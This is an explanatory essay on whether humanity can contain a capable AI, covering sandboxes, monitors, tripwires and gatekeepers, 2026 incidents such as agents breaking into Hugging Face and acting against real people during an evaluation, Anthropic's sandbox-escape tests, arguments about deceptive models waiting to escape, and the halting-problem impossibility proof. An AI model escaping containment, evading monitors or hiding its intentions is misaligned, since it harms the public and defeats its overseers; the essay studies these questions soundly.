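# Can humanity contain a capable AI without having done it before?

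## What does it mean to contain an AI?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world or sending out information, except in ways its keepers allow. Older texts call it "boxing" or "confinement". For years it was a subject for philosophers and a few computer scientists, who wrote about machines that did not yet exist. In 2026 it became a practical problem for the companies that train AI models, because some of their models had become good at breaking into computers.

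On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's rules, a model has critical ability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI could find out whether Astra had reached that level only by testing it on hard hacking problems. If Astra had, it might also be able to break into the computers running the tests. So OpenAI had to decide how strongly to contain Astra before it knew how capable the model was. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements.

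OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, built around 20 recently disclosed flaws in a piece of browser software, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Ten years earlier, in *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had described the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a human at most mental tasks. Careful researchers will want to test such a system before using it, but the testing may itself be unsafe.

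### The parts of a container

An AI's container is everything used to confine it, including people. The first part is the hardware the model runs on. Operators can physically disconnect those machines from every network, creating an air gap. But Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) explained in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an air gap does not stop the system from tampering with its tests, disabling its monitors or altering the hardware so that part of it remains there afterwards. A test result that the system could have edited is of little use as evidence, even if nothing escaped.

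The sandbox runs on the hardware and is a restricted computing environment that gives a program access to only part of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets out what a sandbox should limit for an AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent should see only some of the files, have limited access to the network, and hold only the passwords and keys that its operators have expressly granted. Giving the agent access to even one helper program that runs outside these limits is enough to undermine the protection.

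Network controls determine how far a program could get if its sandbox failed. In August 2026, OpenAI described rebuilding its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a path to the internet (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

Containment also involves a human gatekeeper, who decides what passes between the AI and the outside world. One early proposal, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, would narrow the gatekeeper's task by building a confined system that can only answer questions. According to its abstract, the people reading the answers could still fall into traps, be manipulated, or come to depend on the machine.

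Containing an AI also requires rules for the people who oversee it. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule settles the burden of proof before anyone has an expensive experiment to protect. However, the people who must apply it usually work for the firm that wants the experiment finished, because much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

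An AI escapes when it reaches something outside its container that its keepers meant to keep from it. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. The institute said no model had escaped its sandbox, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, CyberScoop reported. That is a fair description of the sandbox, but containment still failed because the agents affected the world in ways their keepers had not allowed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), which reviews other incidents from that summer, concludes that the testing environment is itself part of the security boundary. The British case suggests that this environment should include the design of the task. The institute seems to agree, since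 the changes it lists in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) include reassessing how it designs its evaluations.

### Prevention, detection and recovery

A container has three jobs. It should prevent escapes, detect any that it fails to prevent, and allow its keepers to recover.

Prevention has the most tools but is never complete. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. They therefore wanted containers to combine several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole container, and to include a way to detect intrusions.

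Detecting a breach is a separate task from preventing one, and a developer can fail at either. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until a week after the intrusion in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It had focused its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Its new system inspects a model's internal activity at each token (a word or fragment of a word) and sends anything suspicious to automated checks that are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs it monitors, which is enough to tempt a developer in a hurry to skip it.

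An older proposal for detection is the tripwire, a hidden check that shuts the system down if it behaves dangerously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested tripwires in his book *Superintelligence*. A system with full control of its hardware could remove them. Babcock and colleagues answered that boundaries inside the container would keep the system from disabling its tripwires or even learning what they are.

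Recovery means shutting the system down, closing the gap it used and repairing what it damaged. This works as long as the keepers control every copy. But an AI model is a set of files, and a copy on a stranger's computer works as well as the original if the hardware can run it. Babcock and colleagues worried that a system could spread across internet-connected computers, or leave dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software built into devices. A dormant copy does nothing that a monitor could notice, so keepers who have deleted many copies still cannot show that they have found the last one. The largest current models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a working copy would probably be harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus, though this protection weakens if equally capable models become smaller. If recovery is impossible, keepers have to rely entirely on prevention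 and early detection, and a week is a long time for an escape to go undetected.

### Alignment, misuse and two kinds of jailbreak

Containment limits what an AI system can do, while alignment is the attempt to give it aims that make escape unattractive. OpenAI's list of safeguards distinguishes alignment, which lowers the chance that a model attempts something harmful, from security measures, which limit what it can reach, and monitoring, which catches what it tries. The last two are forms of containment.

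Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested them in 26 deliberately flawed sandboxes, with bait such as a file of passwords just outside. The tasks nudged the models towards leaving but never permitted it. Each sandbox sat inside a second enclosure that was cut off from the network. InfoCity's *Anthropic разработал тест Siren* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules in 25.8% of cases, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Every sandbox was flawed by design, so better containment cannot explain the fall. The newer models were less inclined to exploit the flaws, at least in this test.

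The low percentages count only misuse of what the agents found, so they are less reassuring to anyone who would count each successful look at forbidden resources as an escape. HeadTopics' *Anthropic réduit les évasions d'IA avec sécurité renforcée* reports that agents tried to look at such resources in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 test scenarios. The researchers also struggled to explain the improvement, which makes it hard to rely on the next model to behave as well. InfoCity reports that a simple measure, explicitly telling agents not to leave the sandbox, sharply reduced the attempts.

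Most writers on containment treat it as secondary to making the system itself safe. Babcock and colleagues called it a tool for developing systems with more robust properties, such as value learning, in which the system learns what humans value and acts to further it, and corrigibility, in which the system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. They thought a system with both would need no container, but that developers were very unlikely to get both right on the first attempt. Turchin (2021) considers confinement a poor solution by itself but a useful addition to others, to be built in several layers like the defences of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI wrote of Astra that its monitoring could not replace good alignment as capabilities grow. Developers still need containment because they have to test whether a model is aligned, and they need somewhere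 to keep it until they have a trustworthy answer.

Safeguards against misuse address a different danger: people who want to use a model for harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests and running software that screens its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak usually means an input that makes a model break its developers' rules. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers have often got through such defences. A team at the AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

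Containment keeps a model from escaping, while misuse safeguards keep users from jailbreaking it, and either can fail while the other holds. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from most people who would misuse it but does nothing to contain it. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testers may switch off a model's misuse safeguards to see everything it can do, as the AI Security Institute had done in the evaluation that went wrong, and the container then has to hold without them.

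By extension, to jailbreak an institution is to get it to set aside its own rules. Suppose OpenAI's monitor raises an alarm during a costly training run, and after 30 minutes nobody can tell whether the alarm is false. The rule is to pause the run. An argument that persuades the team to continue just this once is a jailbreak in this sense, whether it comes from a manager with a deadline, a government, or the model.

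### Three levels of "capable"

Whether humanity can contain a "capable" AI depends a good deal on the adjective, which covers at least three situations.

An AI may be better than its keepers at only one skill. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, played at a superhuman level but, as Babcock and colleagues remark, was no match for people at anything else. Skill at chess doesn't help an AI get out of a container, but skill at hacking can, because a sandbox is software. A model like Astra therefore challenges the technical parts of its container, but it doesn't necessarily have any special power over the gatekeepers or the rules.

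An AI may instead be better than any expert at most skills. It would then surpass both the engineers who built the sandbox and the people trained to resist persuasion or spot a misleading test result. One researcher quoted in the Axios report expected models "actually smarter than us" to succeed in tricking their makers. The people containing the system would still outnumber it, have physical control over it and choose what it sees.

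In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far beyond this, in a passage that Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*. Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set the threshold higher, at systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Their comparison is more relevant here, because an organisation builds a container and can draw on the knowledge of a whole civilisation to do it.

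An argument about one of these cases may not hold for another. Containing a good hacker is little evidence that anyone could contain Good's machine, and we would learn little about Astra from a proof that nobody could. The keepers' abilities change too. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. How quickly systems move from one level to the next also matters a lot. In what Babcock and colleagues call a soft takeoff, capability grows gradually enough for keepers to learn from experiments along the way. In a hard takeoff, perhaps because AI systems begin to improve themselves, capability grows so quickly that experience with weaker systems may be out of date before anyone can use it.

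### Early proposals

The word "leakproof" comes from a talk that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2009. He proposed going slowly and creating AI inside simulated worlds that received no outside input and gave their inhabitants no hint of the simulation. People could watch the simulated minds, but according to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of the talk, those minds must not be able to tell how the watchers react, since they could use the reactions to manipulate them. Chalmers later doubted that a virtual world could hold a superintelligence. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) defined the problem as one of confinement and offered a protocol that might delay the harm while people got some benefit from the AI. In the later *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers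 a little more time.

He then argued, with Babcock and Kramár, for building containment tools before anyone needed them. Forecasts of technology are unreliable (the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933), and secure systems take years of revision and review by independent experts. Some improvements would have to wait for a new generation of the underlying software. They sorted containers into light, medium and heavy, according to how much convenience users give up for security. The heaviest containers have a channel to the outside so narrow that the system cannot send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. The grade a laboratory needs depends on what it thinks the system can do and what goals the system might have. A heavier container is not always safer in practice, because researchers who find it too awkward may break an essential part of it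 to get their work done.

Their agenda had seven parts: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, handling sensitive information, allowing for human weakness, setting tripwires, and making sure the container still holds if one part breaks. They saw encouraging progress on the human side, but wrote in 2017 that researchers had done essentially nothing to stop an AGI from tampering with data and hacking its way to the internet.

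## Does having no experience show that containment will fail?

Nobody has yet had to contain an AI more capable than its keepers. Some people take this as a reason to expect failure, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers have made safeguards against new hazards reliable by watching them fail, working out why, and rebuilding them.
2. The first serious failure to contain a sufficiently capable AI may be irreversible, which would leave nobody in a position to rebuild.
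3. Practice on weaker systems does not show that a container will hold a stronger one.
4. So the first real test will come without the experience that reliability needs.

Even if all of this is true, concluding that containment will fail requires the further claim that first attempts at something this difficult usually fail.

There is plenty of historical support for the idea that reliability comes from failure. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs owe many of their rules to accidents, and pioneers of flight jumped off hilltops, sometimes to their deaths, before anyone built a plane they could control. Space probes are a partial exception, because most missions succeed even though engineers build each probe for a new mission and cannot physically repair it after launch. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, attributes this to theory, since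 engineers can use well-understood physics to design a probe that should work. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes and observations but could not predict what a new recipe would do. So the idea applies when people lack a good theory of what they are building. Containment only partly fits that description, because engineers understand networks and hardware far better than they understand what goes on inside an AI model.

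### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its best-known form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which is about superintelligence, defined as machine intelligence smarter than any living human and smarter than humanity collectively. They argue that there is a gap between the time when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals and the time when it can do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try." Adler quotes this passage in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and adds that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would solve the problem if it had enough attempts, as it has solved other scientific problems.

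The book is about alignment, but containment comes into it in two ways. An escape is one reason there might be no second try, as Adler points out, because nobody can unplug a system that has spread across the internet. Containment also looks like a way to get more tries, because keepers who caught a misaligned system early and switched it off could correct its training and start again. Adler answers that they would then have to catch it the first time it mattered. He admits to being a little torn about this, with good reason, because keepers would then need to get the container right the first time instead of the system's goals, and the container may be easier.

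A container designed to be repaired can still fail in a way that makes repair impossible. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to manage the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. A container's alarms and off-switches, like Viking's radio, are there so that people can correct problems, and a fault in them would leave the keepers unable to do so.

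### What a clean record proves

Suppose a container has had *n* runs without an escape, and each run independently has the same chance *p* of ending in one. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

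After 1,000 runs without an escape, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a million more runs would produce about 3,000 escapes. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a container that fails once in a thousand runs has a 37% chance of getting through its first thousand without a failure, so 1,000 clean runs aren't enough to distinguish it from a sound one. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and even that rate may be too high if a single escape could be irreversible.

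All of this holds only for runs of the same kind. Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. No vacuum chamber on Earth could have reproduced those 11 months. According to Yudkowsky, nobody offers statistical guarantees for space probes because, although the mathematics is valid, the test conditions differ from those of the flight. Likewise, a thousand runs without an escape by one model put no bound on the escape rate of its more capable successor.

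A model that can wait for a better moment makes the problem worse. Suppose a model either would never try to escape or would try only when it expected to succeed, and its keepers don't know which. If no good opportunity comes up during testing, both kinds of model produce a perfect record, so the record doesn't change the odds between them, however many runs it contains. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

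He and Soares had made the same point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on their book's website. Its text also appears in the discussion under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the web forum LessWrong. They imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob should be dictator of the country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

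But real deceivers make mistakes. If a patient model gives itself away with probability *q* in each run, then *n* clean runs multiply the odds that the model is this kind of deceiver by (1 − *q*)^*n*. A thousand clean runs cut those odds by a factor of more than 20,000 if such a model slips once in a hundred runs, but by only about a tenth if it slips once in ten thousand. The strength of the evidence from a clean record therefore depends on how well the model hides, which its keepers do not know in advance.

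### Practice on a series of models

The gradualist reply assumes that slips will be common. In the discussion under *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher objects that Bob's story leaves out most of his career. Developers will build a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and people will trust each with somewhat more. One Bob will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team, and another may be the actual mayor of a town. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds this very unlikely and expects failures that grow in size. People might explain those failures away and still end in catastrophe, but they would have had many earlier chances to prevent it.

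This applies at least as well to containers. If a model can find a hole but can't cover its tracks, the people containing it learn where the hole is. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly this kind of failure. It was serious, but OpenAI discovered it and could learn from it.

Gradual change doesn't help unless people can learn and rebuild between one step and the next. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its borders after the First World War. French planners had studied that war carefully. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another, but France could not learn from the first battalion in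 time to stop the rest. A three-year gap between models that could barely escape and models that could escape for good would give people more time to learn and rebuild. One commenter on *The Problem*, another LessWrong post, judges that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover look three times less likely, though this is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it.

Participants in the *Non-Review* discussion also disagree about whether an AI would wait. A model that could not yet succeed might leave the attempt to a later model, if it cared about that model's success as much as its own. The alignment researcher doubts that any model would identify with its successors so completely. Another participant points out that a model with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs to come along and saw this as its best chance, and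 its keepers would then get a warning. Nobody in the discussion has much evidence about what a real model would do, which probably depends on its goals.

Even if the warnings come, developers may respond by retraining a model until the escape attempts they can see stop. That may remove the model's inclination to escape, or it may teach the model to hide it. One participant worries that developers in the habit of driving failure rates to zero will see any lower rate as progress. The unexplained improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests could reflect either a weaker inclination to escape or better hiding.

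### Slow adoption and ordinary resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Safety concerns slow adoption further in dangerous settings. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since companies could put more of them on the road only as earlier ones proved safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI will likewise have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. For example, people would not give a robot more important work if it had stolen paperclips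 because its owner asked for some "as quickly as possible".

One of their examples gives reason for both worry and reassurance. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the facts it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no use to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease. So good test results failed to carry over to use even for ordinary software, where deception played no part. On the other hand, people discovered the failure in use and could learn from it, which is reassuring only as long as mistakes stay small enough to survive.

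Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limiting an AI's power than in perfecting its goals. They want most of the defences to be outside the model: better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure, and circuit breakers that stop an operation when it crosses a safety threshold. They call deception "a mere engineering problem," one in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the inside of the system. If the outside world is robust enough, an escape need not be a catastrophe. According to Adler, the journalist Timothy B. Lee holds a similar view. Lee fully expects an AI to copy itself out of a laboratory at some point and do significant damage, but he doubts that it could cause human extinction. The escape might then be irreversible, because nobody could recover every copy, but people would still be around to build a better container for the next model.

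For containment, the part about adoption is weaker than the part about resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development. But a model can escape before any business has adopted it. The agents that took action against real people during the British institute's 2026 evaluation were being tested at the time. A laboratory may have to contain its most capable model on the day it finishes training it, or earlier, however slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI. Hardened infrastructure would still help, because it limits what an AI can do wherever the AI came from.

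Narayanan and Kapoor also regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one that is uncertain because we lack knowledge and whose true value may turn out to be zero. The asteroid YR4 illustrates this kind of uncertainty. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and the 2% reflected what the astronomers didn't know until more observations settled the matter. The same could be said of containment failure. With no runs, *n* is zero, so the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)^0, which equals 1 whatever *p* is, and the record is compatible with every escape rate from 0% to 100%. A lack of experience is therefore not evidence that containment will fail or that it will succeed.

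Yudkowsky also draws on the history of hard problems. He writes that when people try something they do not understand, their first dozen ideas fail when put to real use. This is a fair generalisation about engineering, but it is less clear that containment is a typical case. One commenter on his essay notes that both sides in a war get only one try, and that in 1940 the German plan worked. An AI that attempts to escape may also get only one try, if its keepers will shut it down when they catch it. The keepers are still worse off than this comparison suggests, because they have to stop every serious attempt by every capable model, and a single escape may be enough to defeat them.

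Adler doesn't share the book's certainty and thinks certainty is the wrong standard. Even a 1% or 2% chance of killing everyone would be far too high to tolerate if anyone could do something about it. On this view, the people who want to build the system have to show that containment works, and doubters don't have to prove that it will fail.

### Could a better container make things worse?

The arguments so far assume that postponing a failure is good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

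Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful the AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise the AI's expected power at the first failure. The fourth is that nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that nobody should provide the safety measures.

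The argument is hard to dismiss even if failure isn't certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a particular safety measure the first failure would kill 10,000 people, and that with the measure it would come later, when AI was more powerful, and kill a million. If failure is certain, the measure leads to 990,000 more deaths. If the measure instead has a probability *s* of preventing failure for good, the expected death toll is (1 − *s*) × 1,000,000, which is lower than 10,000 only if *s* is more than 99%. A measure with a 90% chance of working would still raise the expected death toll from 10,000 to 100,000.

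Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One, from optimists, is that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this is unlikely because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while doing damage requires hardly any. Even if safety kept pace on average, they argue, it would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would be worse than earlier ones.

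Mitigators accept that a failure will come but try to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. The paper puts containment in this group and objects that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and that some harm, such as death, cannot be undone. But it concedes that handles fixed to the rock face might be a good idea, because although they would help the climber go higher and so raise the height of the fall, they would also give her something to grab as she fell. A container that limits how far an escaped AI can get is more like a handle than like chalk.

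Other critics object to counting only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the objection with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but you should obviously still save it. Similarly, in the invented example above, if the failure that kills a million is coming regardless of what happens earlier, the safety measure saves 10,000 lives and causes no extra deaths. The case against safety measures therefore depends on early disasters changing what people do next. Cappelen and colleagues reply that early disasters might do this, because the destruction of the village could lead the town to protect itself, but they agree that the overall effect is complicated.

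For containers, the most doubtful premise is that safety measures lead to more powerful AI at the time of the first failure. This is true if developers would stop without a good container. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra gives the premise some support, because meeting stricter requirements became the condition for continuing. If developers would continue anyway, the container doesn't make the AI any more powerful when the first failure happens.

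Unlike the climber, developers can practise failing while the stakes are low. Anthropic's flawed sandboxes gave it this kind of practice, because researchers could learn from an escape attempt without anyone being hurt. A container used this way produces the small failures that Yudkowsky's opponents hope to learn from. A container that only keeps the record clean, and persuades everyone that the next model is safe to build, is like the climber's chalk, which helps him climb higher but doesn't protect him if he falls.

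### How much carries over

The dispute is mainly about whether practice with weaker systems shows that a container will hold a stronger one. Few people deny that engineers learn from failure. People do disagree about whether an escape would be irreversible, as Lee's view shows, but those who expect capable systems to fail visibly and often before they become dangerous can accept that it would be and remain optimistic. If practice with weaker systems does not carry over to stronger ones, having built many earlier models gives little protection.

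Both sides accept that some experience with weaker AI systems will carry over to more capable ones. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader collected statements by his critics. Among them, Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Other commenters answer that Yudkowsky has never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, and that his question is whether they will learn enough. One of them concludes that the two sides disagree about quantities, which can't be worked out from the essay or its analogies.

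How well results from weaker systems predict results from stronger ones may be partly easier to estimate for containment than for alignment. Weaker systems differ from stronger ones both in what they can do and in what they have reason to try. Human experts hired to attack a container have every reason to try their hardest, so if they fail, developers need not suspect that they were holding back. A more capable attacker might still succeed. Developers could get some evidence on that by keeping a container unchanged across generations of models and recording how soon it begins to fail. If each container held for several generations, the gradualists' case would be much stronger. If each one failed as soon as the next model arrived, developers would have little reason to trust the container they had built for a model that could escape permanently.

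## Has containment been proved impossible?

A mathematical proof that containment cannot work would settle the question without anyone having to try it. In January 2021, news outlets reported that computer scientists had more or less found one. The Max Planck Society announced in a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". The proof is sound and only a few lines long, but it concerns a narrower task than containing a machine.

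### The halting problem

A computer program is a list of instructions. Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers and prints the answer stops, while one whose last instruction sends the computer back to the first never does. Other programs are harder to judge. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A simple program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping if it finds an exception, but nobody knows whether it would ever stop.

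The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

The proof starts by assuming that somebody has written a checker that is always right. You could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

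### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to dangerous AI. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could decide, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D would harm humans. Take any computation at all, say a program T with an input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

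1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. If T finishes, it does something that harms people.

Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

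This is an unusual meaning of containment. The paper starts with a superintelligence that is already perfectly contained and considers whether experts could test it and decide correctly when to let it out. The proof also relies on T being harmless while it is isolated. So the theorem is about the decision to release a machine, and it assumes that the isolation works.

The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. Any ordinary computer can run HaltHarm, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since a phone app doesn't search for ways to cause harm, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

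It does follow that no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this to a gatekeeper who approves programs by reading them. Suppose the Goldbach program opens a safe, which the rules forbid, if it finds an exception. Anyone watching would notice the safe open, but no amount of watching could establish that it never will. Adding rules can let the gatekeeper approve more harmless programs, but never all of them. Any rulebook that never approves a harmful program must fail to approve some harmless program about as long as the rulebook itself.

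Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only the outputs a program gives for its inputs. On his definition, a contained machine must also leak nothing while it works. If a program wrote a secret into its memory, erased it and gave an innocent answer, anybody watching the memory would still learn the secret. Fox argues that nobody has shown whether a general test for containment in this sense is possible, though he suspects that it isn't. His objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof for harm as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because that proof doesn't use Rice's theorem.

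### What the press made of it

The press release's headline omits the narrower result given lower down, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) opens by reporting that algorithms could not control a super-intelligent AI. Synced (2021) adds that Alfonseca thinks it will also be impossible to fully control AI that is only as intelligent as people.

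The scientists were partly responsible, because they chose the title. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, claimed in its summary that "such containment" was impossible. They kept the title, but by 2021 they had changed the phrase to "total containment" and added a passage accepting that approximate solutions might be possible, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

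### Refusing whatever nobody can prove safe

A keeper could avoid having to sort every program by approving only those that come with a proof of safety and refusing the rest. This would block some harmless programs but never release a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this policy by definition, because they require the control strategy to let harmless programs run. But their concession about error rates allows it, since the theorem doesn't rule out a keeper whose only errors are refusing harmless programs. Pérez-Acle likewise shows that a gatekeeper can have a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, if it may leave other programs undecided.

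Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, makes a related complaint in the press release. He says that if the containment algorithm never finished, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. But this is a problem only for people who need an answer, because an AI kept locked up until the check is complete would stay locked up if the check never ended.

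This policy may also keep every useful AI locked up. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, the techniques for proving software correct work only on highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers. A superintelligence restricted in the same way could not work on the problems people most want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change.

Pérez-Acle's simulations bear on how often a keeper would have to refuse something harmless. They covered 2.2 million random programs, along with some designed to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle concluded that the obstacle comes from hostile design and is not typical of programs in general. This is encouraging for ordinary software, but a capable AI might write hostile programs. Even then, a strict keeper would lose only the use of those programs.

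### Analysing one system

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge pointed out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, which is predictable. Engineers have also proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. CSER disputes the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, since developers could build one that doesn't. People can follow any program with pencil and paper, yet we would hardly call them unpredictable in principle.

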